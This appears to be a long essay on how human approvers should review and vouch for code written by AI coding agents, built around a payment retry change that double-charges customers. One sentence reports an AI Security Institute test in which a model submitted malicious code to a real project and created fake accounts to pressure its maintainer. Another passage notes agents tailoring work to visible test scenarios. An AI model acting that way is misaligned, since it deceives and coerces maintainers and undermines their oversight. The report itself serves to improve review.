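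At 300 lines an hour, the colleague needs two hours to read the 600-line retry change, and should take a break halfway. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, which also means at least two sittings. If the team received ten such changes a day, reading them would take 20 hours.

| Reading rate | One 600-line change | Ten changes |
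|---|---|---|
| 300 lines an hour | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | 1 hour 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| 450 lines an hour | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,200 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

If the team has five engineers and each change has one reader, reading everything at the slowest rate would take each engineer four hours a day. If a separate owner also reads every line, the total doubles to 40 hours, which is the entire working day of all five. With one reader per change and only an hour a day each, the engineers must either read 1,200 lines an hour or read a quarter of the code at the slowest rate and leave the rest unread.

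These rates are only a rough guide. The Cisco reviewers were reading code written by people, and their speeds varied enormously. The study measured how many defects they found, so someone working at 600 lines an hour may still read every line but catch fewer defects. Reviewers may also go faster through simple changes, which have fewer defects to find, so speed may not fully explain the lower counts. Repetitive test code also takes less time to review than a retry scheduler. Still, five spare hours would be enough only if the estimate were several times too high.

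Osmani says the expectation that a human reads every line "is over". Osmani gets more pull requests in a day than one person could carefully read in an evening, so Claude Code or Codex sorts them by risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and reads the dangerous ones properly. Five minutes on a 600-line change works out to 7,200 lines an hour, sixteen times the speed at which most of the Cisco reviews were already below average.

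Giving some changes only a quick check may be a sensible use of a reviewer's time, as long as later readers can tell which changes those were. The payment company could borrow Google's rule for partial reviews and ask approvers to name the files they read. An approver could still exaggerate, but the engineer tracing the double charge would know whether anyone had claimed to read the file that creates the payment identifier.

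## Must the approver understand agent-written code?

Even if the colleague lists the file that creates the payment identifier among those they read, they may have read the line without seeing what it would do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 56% said they inspected the diff when reviewing an agent's code, and 53% said they focused on understanding the approach behind it. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents.

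Engineers disagree about whether an approver has to understand such code, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

### Four grades of understanding

Much simplified, the core of the agent's retry change might look like this:

```
repeat up to 4 times:
    key   = new_identifier()
    reply = bank.charge(card, amount, key)
    if reply is "paid":
        ledger.record(payment)
        stop
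    wait one hour
```

The least demanding kind of understanding is being able to say what the change is for. For example, the service retries a failed charge up to three times so that a brief fault at the bank doesn't cost the company a sale. An approver can learn this from the description without opening the code.

It is harder to predict what the code will do with a given input. Suppose a customer owes £40, and the bank takes the money but its reply never arrives. An approver who can predict the outcome could fill in this table:

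| Attempt | Identifier | What the bank does | Reply received | Total taken | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Takes £40 | None | £40 | £0 |
| 2 | B | Sees a new payment and takes £40 | "Paid" | £80 | £40 |

The ledger shows a single payment of £40, so the company's own records look right. The approver can't make this prediction from the diff alone and must also know that the bank treats a new identifier as a new payment.

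An approver may also be able to explain why the code works this way. Perhaps the new identifiers are there for a good reason, such as the bank rejecting any request that reuses the identifier of a declined payment. A human author would probably remember running into that. An agent can give a reason when asked, but the reason may merely fit the code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a transcript of a model's reasoning may be confabulated. The approver can still check the bank's documentation for a reason to keep the line, and finding one is nearly as useful as knowing why the agent wrote it.

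Finally, an approver may understand the code well enough to repair it. If the bank does reject reused identifiers after a decline, a correct repair creates a new identifier then, but keeps the same one when the reply is missing. The obvious fix, creating the identifier once before the loop, would prevent double charges but break every retry of a declined card. An agent could write the correct repair, but someone has to recognise that the simpler one is wrong.

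An approver can use AI to reach any of these grades. Torvalds has used it to help him follow difficult patches, according to Slashdot. Predictions are the easiest to check, because the approver can run the code on the same input and compare the result with the prediction.

### What readers take an approval to mean

Voss argues in *The Merge Is the Signature* that everybody assumes, without saying so, that an approval means "a person understood this change". Voss seems to mean that the reviewer could predict what the change would do in production. But the same mark can come from a reviewer who opened 400 lines late in the afternoon and approved them because a colleague was waiting. A rule may also have merged the change without anyone looking. An engineer searching for a fault can't tell which of these happened.

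Voss thinks agents have made the problem worse by removing clues that reviewers relied on. A vague variable name suggested that the author wasn't sure what the variable held. Code that handled an empty list but not a missing one suggested which cases the author had considered, and so where to look for other mistakes. An agent's code looks equally polished throughout, including the faulty line in the retry loop. About half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

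Voss asserts what readers infer from an approval without measuring it. Some readers, such as auditors, may not need to infer that anyone understood the code.

A team can also correct a false impression by either requiring approvers to understand the code or making clear when they haven't. Voss accepts the second remedy for automatic merges, such as minor updates to outside libraries, as long as the history permanently marks them as automatic. The same remedy should work for a person's quick look if the record describes it as one. Voss's argument therefore supports honest labels more strongly than it supports a general duty to understand the code.

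### Did approvers understand code that people wrote?

Reviewers were approving changes they didn't fully understand long before coding agents arrived. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without commenting. Those reviewers may still have understood the code they approved. But authors pushed further edits more often after these silent approvals than after approvals with comments, and reviewers couldn't have understood those later edits when they approved.

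Reviewers who commented had read at least some of the code, but in Zhong and colleagues' study, many of their opening comments were attempts to understand it. Some submitters didn't understand their changes either. In *Pull Requests Were Never Really About the Code*, Hughes (2026) recalls wondering whether colleagues had pasted in answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, without understanding them. Al Viro, a kernel developer, said in 2025 that people had for years been sending the kernel machine-generated patches they didn't understand. As Corbet reported, Viro called AI tools "a force multiplier" for these people.

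An approval was never reliable evidence that the approver understood the change. But the author usually had some understanding of it, so this doesn't show that understanding was unnecessary. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report that reviewers of human-written code mainly struggle to work out what a colleague intended. The reviewer could ask that colleague, and often knew what they tended to get right. When an agent writes the change, possibly nobody understands it better than the approver, even if the approver's understanding is shallow.

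### Asking the submitter to explain

Hughes would make the submitter responsible for understanding the change. Hughes has reviewed pull requests for over a decade and increasingly spends reviews trying to work out whether the submitter understands the code. This is hard to tell from the diff, since an agent's output may look plausible whether the submitter directed it carefully or accepted whatever it produced. Submitters should therefore explain the intent of a change, its trade-offs and how it fits into the system before the review starts. The kernel's rules require something similar of submitters, and Viro wanted somebody to be able to handle "active questioning" about any patch, whatever its origin.

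Hughes used to do this in person. One colleague had overhauled an internal tool for machine-learning experiments, changing more than a hundred files. Hughes couldn't have understood the change from the diff, so the colleague explained each major decision. Hughes disagreed with some of them but came away confident that the colleague knew exactly how the new system worked.

One question Hughes asked authors was "What happens if this call fails?", which is the right question about the retry change. Suppose the engineer answers that the service waits an hour and tries again. A colleague who knows how banks behave will ask what happens if the first attempt succeeded, but one who doesn't may accept the engineer's answer, which is clear, confident and true. The approver can leave much of the code to the submitter, but needs to know enough about payments to notice what the explanation leaves out.

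Hughes accepts that teams can't talk through every change and suggests that submitters write structured explanations instead. Written explanations lose much of the benefit of a conversation, because the agent that wrote the code can also write a persuasive account of its trade-offs. A submitter has less opportunity to consult the agent while answering questions live. A team could reserve a few minutes of live questions for changes where a mistake would be serious, and accept written explanations for the others.

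### Checking behaviour instead of lines

An approver can also ask for evidence that the change works, however well anyone understands it. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, proposes a "PR Contract" with four parts that the submitter fills in. For the retry change, the engineer might write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What and why | Retries failed card charges up to three times, so that brief bank faults don't lose sales |
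| Proof that it works | All tests pass; log attached of a successful retry with a simulated bank |
| Risk and the AI's role | High, because it handles payments; an agent wrote the code and the tests |
| Where to focus the review | How we identify repeated attempts at one payment |

The last entry would lead the colleague almost directly to the fault. But an engineer who hadn't thought about repeated attempts would write something else there, such as "the timing of retries".

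Osmani thinks understanding is still necessary even when there is evidence. He says developers should never commit code they can't explain, and that changes to payments need a person to think through how someone could attack or abuse them. He also quotes a developer with a looser standard, Peter Steinberger, who watches the agent work and sometimes looks at key parts but says "most code I don't read". In a team, the equivalent would be an approver who checks the request and the running product and leaves reading the code to AI reviewers.

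For some changes, testing the code would be better than reading it. Suppose an agent rewrites the program that produces a company's monthly sales report, aiming to get the same figures faster. Running both versions on the last five years of data and comparing the results gives stronger evidence than any approver's opinion of the code, because the old data contain most of the situations the program will have to handle. Testing is less reliable for code that retries failed operations, since the situation that exposes a fault may not arise during a week of trials.

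### Are agents like compilers?

Compilers already produce code that hardly anyone reads, translating what programmers write into instructions for the processor. Torvalds compared AI tools to compilers in October 2026, during the kernel's argument over disclosing AI use. According to Linuxiac, he sarcastically suggested banning compilers, so that developers would have to prove they understood their programs by writing the processor's instructions themselves.

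He was arguing against banning AI for particular kinds of work. He still expected contributors to understand their code, so his comparison doesn't excuse an approver from understanding code an agent wrote, though someone could easily cite it as an excuse.

Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, finds that the comparison between agents and compilers doesn't yet hold as an argument about review. Compilers are deterministic, meaning they produce the same output from the same input, and programmers have had decades to confirm this. But determinism isn't the most important difference, because an agent that gave the same answer to the same request every time could still produce the same double charge every time.

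More importantly, a compiler's instructions are more complete than an agent's. A programming language's specification defines what each program should do. If the code creates an identifier inside a loop, the compiled program must create one on every pass, or the compiler is faulty. The programmer has already made that decision, and a colleague can review it in the code. A request for an agent to "retry failed charges" doesn't specify whether a second attempt counts as the same payment. The agent has to decide, and the code may be the first place anyone can see its decision.

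The contrast isn't absolute. The specification of C, the kernel's main language, leaves some cases undefined, and in those cases a compiler may do something the programmer didn't expect. If a team gave an agent a specification precise enough to cover lost replies, then used a tool to prove that the code met it, the approver could reasonably read the specification instead of the code, though an ordinary prompt is far less precise than such a specification.

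Slashdot, drawing on other news sites, reports that Torvalds himself posted kernel patches in the same month for which Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation. Claude Code had also reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks, one of which showed a 23-fold improvement under artificial conditions. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. This is only one change, and human programmers also write race conditions, but it still needed reviewers to examine how it worked, even with an expert submitter, tests and impressive benchmark results.

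### Can tests replace understanding if the agent wrote them?

Few developers rely on tests alone. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code, and more said they inspected the diff.

A test sets up a situation, runs the code and compares the result with what its author expected. If the agent misunderstood the situation when it wrote the code, it can repeat the misunderstanding in the test. Compare a test that the agent might write for the retry loop with one by somebody who knows that replies can get lost:

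| | The agent's test | A test with a lost reply |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The simulated bank takes nothing and doesn't reply | The simulated bank takes £40 and doesn't reply |
| Second attempt | It takes £40 and replies "paid" | It takes another £40 if the identifier is new, then replies "paid" |
| Check | The ledger shows one payment of £40 | The customer has paid £40 in total |
| Result with the faulty code | Pass | Fail, because the customer has paid £80 |

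The person who wrote the second test needed to understand banks, but didn't need to have seen the agent's loop. A test can therefore save an approver from predicting how the code behaves in a particular case, provided someone knew that the case mattered. The approver then has to judge the list of cases, which for the retry change is much shorter than 600 lines.

Holkeri suggests several ways to make agents' tests more trustworthy. One is to write the tests before the code, so that the agent can't adjust them to match a faulty implementation. If the code came first, the agent should at least remove it temporarily and confirm that the tests fail. This check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. It wouldn't catch the problem here, because the agent's test would fail without the retry code and pass once the agent restored it, even though the restored code would still cause double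 charges.

Holkeri also recommends having a separate agent check the code, without being able to change it and without the coding agent knowing the checks in advance. This agent might well check for lost replies, a familiar hazard in payment systems. It would be less likely to check for a peculiarity of one bank that appears in neither its instructions nor its training. Another method is to test against a full imitation of the outside service. Holkeri reports that the software company StrongDM does this and stores the test scenarios outside the codebase, where its coding agents can't tailor their work to them. An imitation bank would expose the double charge if its builders had copied how the real bank treats identifiers.

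An approver who relies on tests should at least know who wrote them. During the Linux kernel's debate about its Assisted-by tag, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version that noted what the AI had done: "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". The kernel has since retired the tag, but the note would fit in any change description. An approver who saw "tests" in it would know that the tests may share the code's assumptions and pass for that reason.

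### Letting risk decide

No team can examine every change as closely as the retry loop deserves, and many changes don't need that much scrutiny. Holkeri, whose employer Swarmia sells tools for measuring engineering work, suggests that teams ask how much damage a mistake would do, how quickly they could notice and undo it, and whether they are comfortable not fully understanding that part of the codebase. Changes to payments, authentication or infrastructure would get stricter review, while low-risk changes could go out after automated checks alone. Several companies, including Vercel and Ona, already have policies roughly like this.

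The retry change is clearly high-risk by these tests. The company can revert the code in minutes, but that doesn't undo the charges. It still has to find the affected customers and refund them, using a ledger that shows nothing wrong.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues apply the same idea within a single change. They asked 17 practitioners what made agents' multi-file changes difficult to review, and the group gave problems of trust 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Because an agent presents its weak code as confidently as its strong code, reviewers can't tell where to concentrate and fall back on checking everything. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a better process, which has three levels:

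- an overview, with diagrams and a guided explanation of the whole change;
- an analysis of each file, with estimates of risk and an AI "judge" that marks areas needing attention;
- a close review of "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests.

The researchers built a prototype and showed practitioners an animation of it in a survey. They received 97 responses, discarded 54 that appeared to be written by AI, and kept 43. On a five-point scale, the overview averaged 3.50, the file analysis 3.69 and the review of chunks 3.91. Respondents liked the help with close reading best, which gives little sign that they wanted to stop reading code. This evidence is modest, since about a third of the respondents had taken part in the workshops and none had used the tool on their own code.

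The process might not have caught the double charge. The practitioners' sketch estimates risk from history, treating rarely changed lines as more dangerous to edit. If the retry loop is in a new file, it has no history. The AI judge could still flag it, though the researchers acknowledge that its verdicts are as opaque as the code it judges.

Sorting whole changes by risk has a similar weakness, because someone has to partly understand a change before calling it safe. Suppose an agent later edits one line in a shared settings file, so that the service waits 5 seconds for replies instead of 30. The change is tiny and looks harmless, and a rule based on file paths would let it through unread because it touches no payment code. But a bank reply that takes 10 seconds would now count as missing, so the retry loop would send a second charge, and double charges would become much more common.

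Teams also need a way to decide when they can stop reading a category of changes. Itamar Friedman, who heads the review-tool company Qodo, suggests waiting until people have had nothing to add to the automated review on roughly 100 pull requests. AI Engineer's *The Last Human Code Review* (2026), an account of Friedman's talk, rightly calls this a rule of thumb, not a safety guarantee. Even if 3% of changes deserved a human comment, a team would have about a 5% chance of seeing 100 in a row that didn't (0.97 to the 100th power). A company merging forty changes a day could then miss about one a day that deserved a comment. Reviewers may also have stopped commenting because they stopped looking closely, as Yu and colleagues suspect happens when people review many agent-written changes.

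A team might have good reason to merge each of a thousand small changes to one part of a system unread, and then find that nobody can predict how that part behaves. Agarwal and colleagues include this "comprehension debt" among the factors in their theory of how agents affect review. It is a reason to read some low-risk changes anyway, especially in code the company expects to keep for years.

Risk is still the best basis for deciding how much an approver must understand, if teams apply it to parts of a change as well as to whole changes. For a corrected spelling mistake, the approver only needs to know what the change is for. For the retry change, someone other than the submitter should be able to predict what happens to the customer's money when the bank declines a charge, replies late or doesn't reply at all. That person can use tests or the submitter's explanation to work this out, and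 doesn't need to know the other 500-odd lines equally well.

### What would the approver write down?

Suppose the engineer has corrected the retry code and the colleague is ready to approve it. Under each of these views, the colleague would write a different statement in place of "LGTM".

| View | What the approval might record |
|---|---|
| The approver must understand the code (Voss) | "If the bank's reply is lost, the next attempt uses the same identifier, so the customer pays once." |
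| The submitter must understand it (Hughes) | "I asked the engineer about lost replies and declined cards, and was satisfied with both explanations. I didn't trace the code myself." |
| The approver checks evidence (Osmani) | "I saw the results of a test in which the bank took the money and its reply was lost. The customer paid once. The agent didn't write this test." |
| Risk decides (Holkeri, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues) | "High risk: I traced the identifier through the bank and scheduler code, and skimmed the rest." For a low-risk change: "Merged by rule; nobody read it." |

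A careless approver could copy any of these statements from an earlier review, and an agent could write them all. But a specific statement is useful even when the approver has missed something. If the colleague had written "a failed charge is tried again up to three times" when approving the original code, the engineer tracing the double charge a year later could see that the colleague had considered failed charges but hadn't mentioned lost replies.

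## Can an approver vouch that agent-written code is correct?

A colleague can accurately write that the original retry code tries a failed charge up to three times, but the code still charges some customers twice. To vouch for the code, the colleague would have to correctly understand what both the code and the bank do, and compare the two. Approvers often didn't do this when people wrote all the code, so this section begins with what review achieved then.

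### What review caught before agents

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They watched 17 people from 16 product teams review changes, then interviewed them. They also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

In Bacchelli and Bird's study, the most common reason for doing reviews was to find defects. One senior tester called reviews "a great source of bugs" and said they were sometimes cheaper than testing. But only a small proportion of review comments were about defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Reviews helped more than people expected with spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of its members' work and producing better solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that the key to reviewing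 was understanding the change and its context, and that the review tools of the time gave little help with this.

At Microsoft, the discussion before an approval was usually mostly about something other than whether the code was correct. Counting comments may undervalue review, though, since one comment that prevents charging a customer twice is worth more than fifty about variable names.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examines whether better-reviewed code had fewer defects after release. The researchers studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, which are used in image processing. For each component (a directory of code), they measured coverage, the share of changes that someone had reviewed, and participation, how involved reviewers were. They counted the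 defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their regressions adjusted for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size, complexity and earlier faults.

Low participation was associated with up to five additional defects in a component, and low coverage with up to two. Coverage was the less reliable predictor. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but it added significantly to the explanation of defects in only two.

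| Release | Changes reviewed | Components with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 98% | 19% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 96% | 14% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 98% | 11% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 39% | 9% |

Qt's developers reviewed almost every change in version 5.0.0, yet about a fifth of its components had defects. VTK had much less review and a smaller share of faulty components. The projects differ too much for this to show that review was useless. Qt had nearly three times as much code, for example, and its users may have reported more bugs. But an approval didn't guarantee that a change was free of defects.

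*An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh's later version of the study, added reviewers' expertise to the factors linked with defects. Thongtanunam and colleagues studied six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, and similarly found that modules with a larger proportion of reviewers who lacked expertise in them were more likely to have defects after release.

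These results are all correlations, and a team in a hurry may both review less and write worse code. Still, they give some reason to believe that an approval is better evidence of correctness when a knowledgeable reviewer took an active part. Even such a reviewer can miss many bugs. Sashiko, the AI service that reviews kernel patches, found about half of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed, and the kernel's Reviewed-by statement does not guarantee that the code works.

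### Which clues disappear with the author?

Reviewers have long judged a change partly by who wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners which clues influence their initial trust in a change. Respondents answered separately for changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI, and could choose any number of clues.

| Clue | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
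|---|---|---|
| The author's track record | 77.9% | Not offered |
| The author's experience | 59.6% | Not offered |
| Familiarity with this part of the code | 72.5% (the author's) | 44.1% (the prompter's) |
| The prompter's expertise | Not offered | 57.5% |
| The AI tool's reputation | Not offered | 32.3% |
| The size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |

An author's record helps a reviewer predict their mistakes. A colleague who has looked after the bank connection for five years has probably dealt with lost replies before, so the reviewer can spend more time on the scheduler, which the colleague knows less well. An agent may have an excellent record on the same codebase, but the company may switch to another model next month, and success with the scheduler doesn't show that the agent knows how this bank behaves.

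The prompter's knowledge is a weaker clue than an author's, because an engineer who prompts an agent influences the code only through their request and later corrections, while one who writes the code uses what they know about banks in almost every line. Respondents seem to have recognised this difference, as far fewer chose the prompter's familiarity with the code than the author's.

A submitter's confidence may also mislead the approver. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who had the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Today's agents write much better code than the assistants of 2023, so the finding about security may no longer hold. The finding about confidence is still a reason for approvers not to treat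 "I've checked it" as evidence.

Reviewers can also ask for an explanation, but they expect less from one when the code is AI-written. When a change contains complicated logic, 70.9% of respondents ask the author to clarify it if a human wrote the code, and 50.0% ask the prompter if an AI did. One respondent explained that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer has to work out alone whether something odd is a mistake.

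Losing these clues isn't entirely bad for correctness, because an approver who can't rely on the author has to examine the code or admit that nobody has. For complicated logic in human-written changes, 52.6% of respondents said they sometimes trust the author's reasoning. A reviewer who does that hasn't checked the code, however good the author's record. Only 15.0% said they would trust an AI's output because the tests passed, though the two options differ in more than authorship, so the comparison is rough.

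Reviewers could usually assume that a colleague meant well, but they can't assume the same of an agent. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

### Does an AI label change the decision?

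If reviewers trust AI-written code less, telling them that AI wrote it might make them more careful. Researchers have tested this by showing people code with different labels, with mixed results.

In a 2020 experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the changes labelled as a machine's, but the difference was small, and the machine was an automatic repair tool that predates today's language models.

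In 2024, Tang and colleagues had 28 people check and repair code that a language model had written. Participants who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at the task. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants couldn't reliably recognise machine-generated code without being told. These results support telling reviewers when a model wrote the code, but the participants worked on short pieces of code in a laboratory, and they were repairing it rather than deciding whether a team should merge it.

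The largest experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, meaning an edit to a particular piece of code that someone suggests in response to a review comment. On GitHub, a developer can accept such a revision with a single click.

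The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination, so nobody could compare the labels. Some revisions were correct and others weren't, which allowed the researchers to classify each decision:

| | Participant accepts the revision | Participant rejects the revision |
|---|---|---|
| The revision is correct | Appropriate | Under-compliance |
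| The revision is incorrect | Over-compliance | Appropriate |

For example, the simple fix to the retry code is to create the identifier once, before the loop. If the bank rejects reused identifiers after a decline, a developer who accepted that fix would be over-complying.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and Singh and colleagues found no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

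The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of less than ten percentage points in acceptance rates between the two labels, if half the participants saw each label (about 190 per group) and around half of each group accepted the revision. But if a label had made reviewers much more careful, the effect would probably have shown up.

More worryingly, Singh and colleagues' participants were worse at rejecting bad code when it was complex, which is often when a team most wants someone to vouch for it. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that complex code is mentally demanding and may lead reviewers to fall back on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion is available. Whether or not that is the reason, a company could help its approvers more by having the agent simplify or split up the retry change than by labelling it "AI-generated".

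### What reviewers say they require

When Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners directly, authorship seemed to matter a great deal. Of the 239 respondents, 64.9% gave AI-written changes a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated AI-written changes higher. The typical difference was one point on a five-point scale and was similar for experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

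Respondents also chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. They answered another question about what they typically do if part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available.

| Response | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
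| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| **If doubt remains** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents most often based approval of a human-written change on a set of tests, and approval of an AI-written change on their own reasoning, which is close to what vouching requires. However, about half gave the same answer for both kinds of change.

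Their answers about method don't fully fit this standard. More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests when checking complicated logic in an AI-written change (65.0% compared with 52.1%), and more would rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% compared with 11.1%). But fewer would step through the code in their heads (46.2% compared with 56.4%). Some may reason through critical cases by running them, which is often a better method. Others may have chosen the most rigorous-sounding standard without thinking about how they would meet it.

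Rahman and colleagues, in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, also asked how willing reviewers were to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For all eight types of change, respondents who were less willing to accept the AI's version outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 respondents to 39) and largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does (146 to 21).

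A refactor should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but passing tests confirm this only for the behaviour somebody thought to test. If a program has always rounded half-pennies up and no test checks this, an agent can reorganise the code so that it rounds them down, and every test will still pass. A colleague who had worked on the program might know about the rounding and mention it.

These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of authorship. The question about the AI's version always came second, which encouraged respondents to contrast it with the first, and it specifically mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds.

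### Do reviewers meet their own standards?

The survey records what people say they do. A reviewer who says "I block the change" may be remembering their best reviews or giving the answer they think a responsible engineer should give.

Repository records show a smaller difference between human-written and agent-written changes. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Most rejections of agents' pull requests were due to circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change, rather than flaws in the code. Projects merged a similar proportion of each without further edits, and when changes did need revision, how often developers revised them did not differ significantly. These figures come from the earlier months of coding agents, and the pattern isn't settled.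 Agarwal and colleagues note that other studies found higher acceptance rates for changes by Claude and Codex than for those by people.

A reviewer who blocks a change until someone resolves a doubt may still accept it later, so acceptance rates can't directly refute the survey. But more blocking should produce more questions or revisions. The revision figures show no sign of this, and the review conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied were only slightly longer for agents' code.

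The survey and the experiment by Singh and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Survey respondents were considering a whole situation, including who prompted the agent, whether that person understood the result and who wrote the tests. Participants in the experiment had only a piece of code and a label. Reviewers may sincerely hold AI-written changes to a higher standard because of everything that usually comes with them, yet hardly react to the label alone.

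The experiment deserves more weight on whether an approver can vouch for the code, because the researchers knew which revisions were correct and could see which reviewers were right. The survey can't show whether suspicious reviewers are more accurate, because a team that blocks more changes will let fewer bad ones through and delay more good ones even if its judgement is no better.

Blocking also catches only the faults that make a reviewer uneasy. Suppose 10 of 100 agent-written changes are faulty, and a reviewer has lingering doubts about 20 of the 100. If the doubts are unrelated to the faults, about two of the faulty changes will be among those 20, and a reviewer who blocks all 20 will still confidently approve the other eight or so. Doubts are usually better than random, but code that looks right weakens the link between doubts and faults. Among the 158 respondents who explained why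 AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29.1% described code that was plausible but wrong, and 40.5% mentioned that the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its business. The retry code has both problems, and a reviewer who had no doubts about it would have no reason to block it.

### What can the agent's own tests prove?

If an agent's code passes tests that the same agent wrote, the code does what the agent expected in the situations it thought to test. The tests may have helped the agent find and correct dozens of small errors. They will also help later, when another change accidentally breaks the code.

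Tests can't show that the agent expected the right thing, as the simulated bank in the retry change's tests illustrated. This helps explain why respondents said they would run tests more often on AI-written changes but accept test results less often as a reason to approve.

Suppose an agent writes 100 changes. It makes a slip in six of them, such as forgetting that a list may be empty, and in four it misunderstands what the code is supposed to do. Its own tests expose five of the slips, which it fixes before review. They expose none of the misunderstandings, because the agent based the tests on the same mistaken ideas. Then somebody who knows the subject reads the expected result of each test and recognises two of the four misunderstandings.

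| Stage | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Faulty changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first version | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| After the agent's own tests | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After someone checks the expected results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent's tests halve the number of faulty changes in this example, so they should reassure an approver somewhat. But they also change the kind of fault that remains. Four of the five faulty changes that reach the approver are misunderstandings, so rereading the code for slips can find at most one of the five. The approver's time is better spent checking the assumptions behind the code, especially those about things outside it.

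In practice, tests don't separate faults this neatly. An agent sometimes discovers a misunderstanding while writing a test, especially if the test runs against the real service instead of a simulated one. A reviewer who shares the agent's misunderstanding will find the test's expected results sensible.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools show which agent-generated tests have expected results that someone has independently checked. On the retry change, an approver who saw that a person had checked only three of the forty passing tests would know how little of the evidence was independent of the agent. The tool would also have to record who did the checking, since a check by the person who wrote an incomplete prompt is weaker evidence than one by the team that deals with the bank.

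A fifth of respondents said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves, which gives the approver a second version to compare with the agent's. Nobody would rewrite all 600 lines of the retry change, but a colleague could rewrite its central loop, which is only a few lines long. If the colleague's loop reuses the same identifier and the agent's creates a new one for each attempt, the colleague knows to check which behavior the bank requires. Comparing the two loops can't settle that, because either could be wrong about the bank.

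An approver can therefore vouch for agent-written code most safely by stating what the code assumes about outside systems. For the corrected retry change, the colleague might write, "If the bank treats a repeated identifier as the same payment, a lost reply won't cause a second charge." The colleague can support this by tracing the identifier through the code and running the case. Someone can check separately whether the bank does treat repeated identifiers that way, using its documentation or test system. If a customer is charged twice anyway, the investigating engineer can start by checking whether the bank or the code behaved differently from the colleague's statement.

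## Who looks after an agent-written change once it is merged?

The engineer investigating a double charge can use the colleague's statement to decide where to look first. Someone must then repair the code, refund the customers and find out whether other features relied on the faulty behaviour. Later, someone may have to rework the retry code because the bank has changed its systems. An approver who makes the fourth claim, accepting responsibility, agrees to do such work or make sure somebody does.

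An owner's approval rarely settles who will look after an agent-written change once it is merged, since projects such as Chromium give that duty to whoever is listed as an owner. For most code, teams turned to the author.

### Why the author used to do it

The author could usually repair the code faster than anyone else and was easy to find. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line, but not who approved the change. Authors care about being named there. Jon Wiggins, an engineer quoted by GitHub, feels obliged to clean up an agent's code "before my name shows up in git blame".

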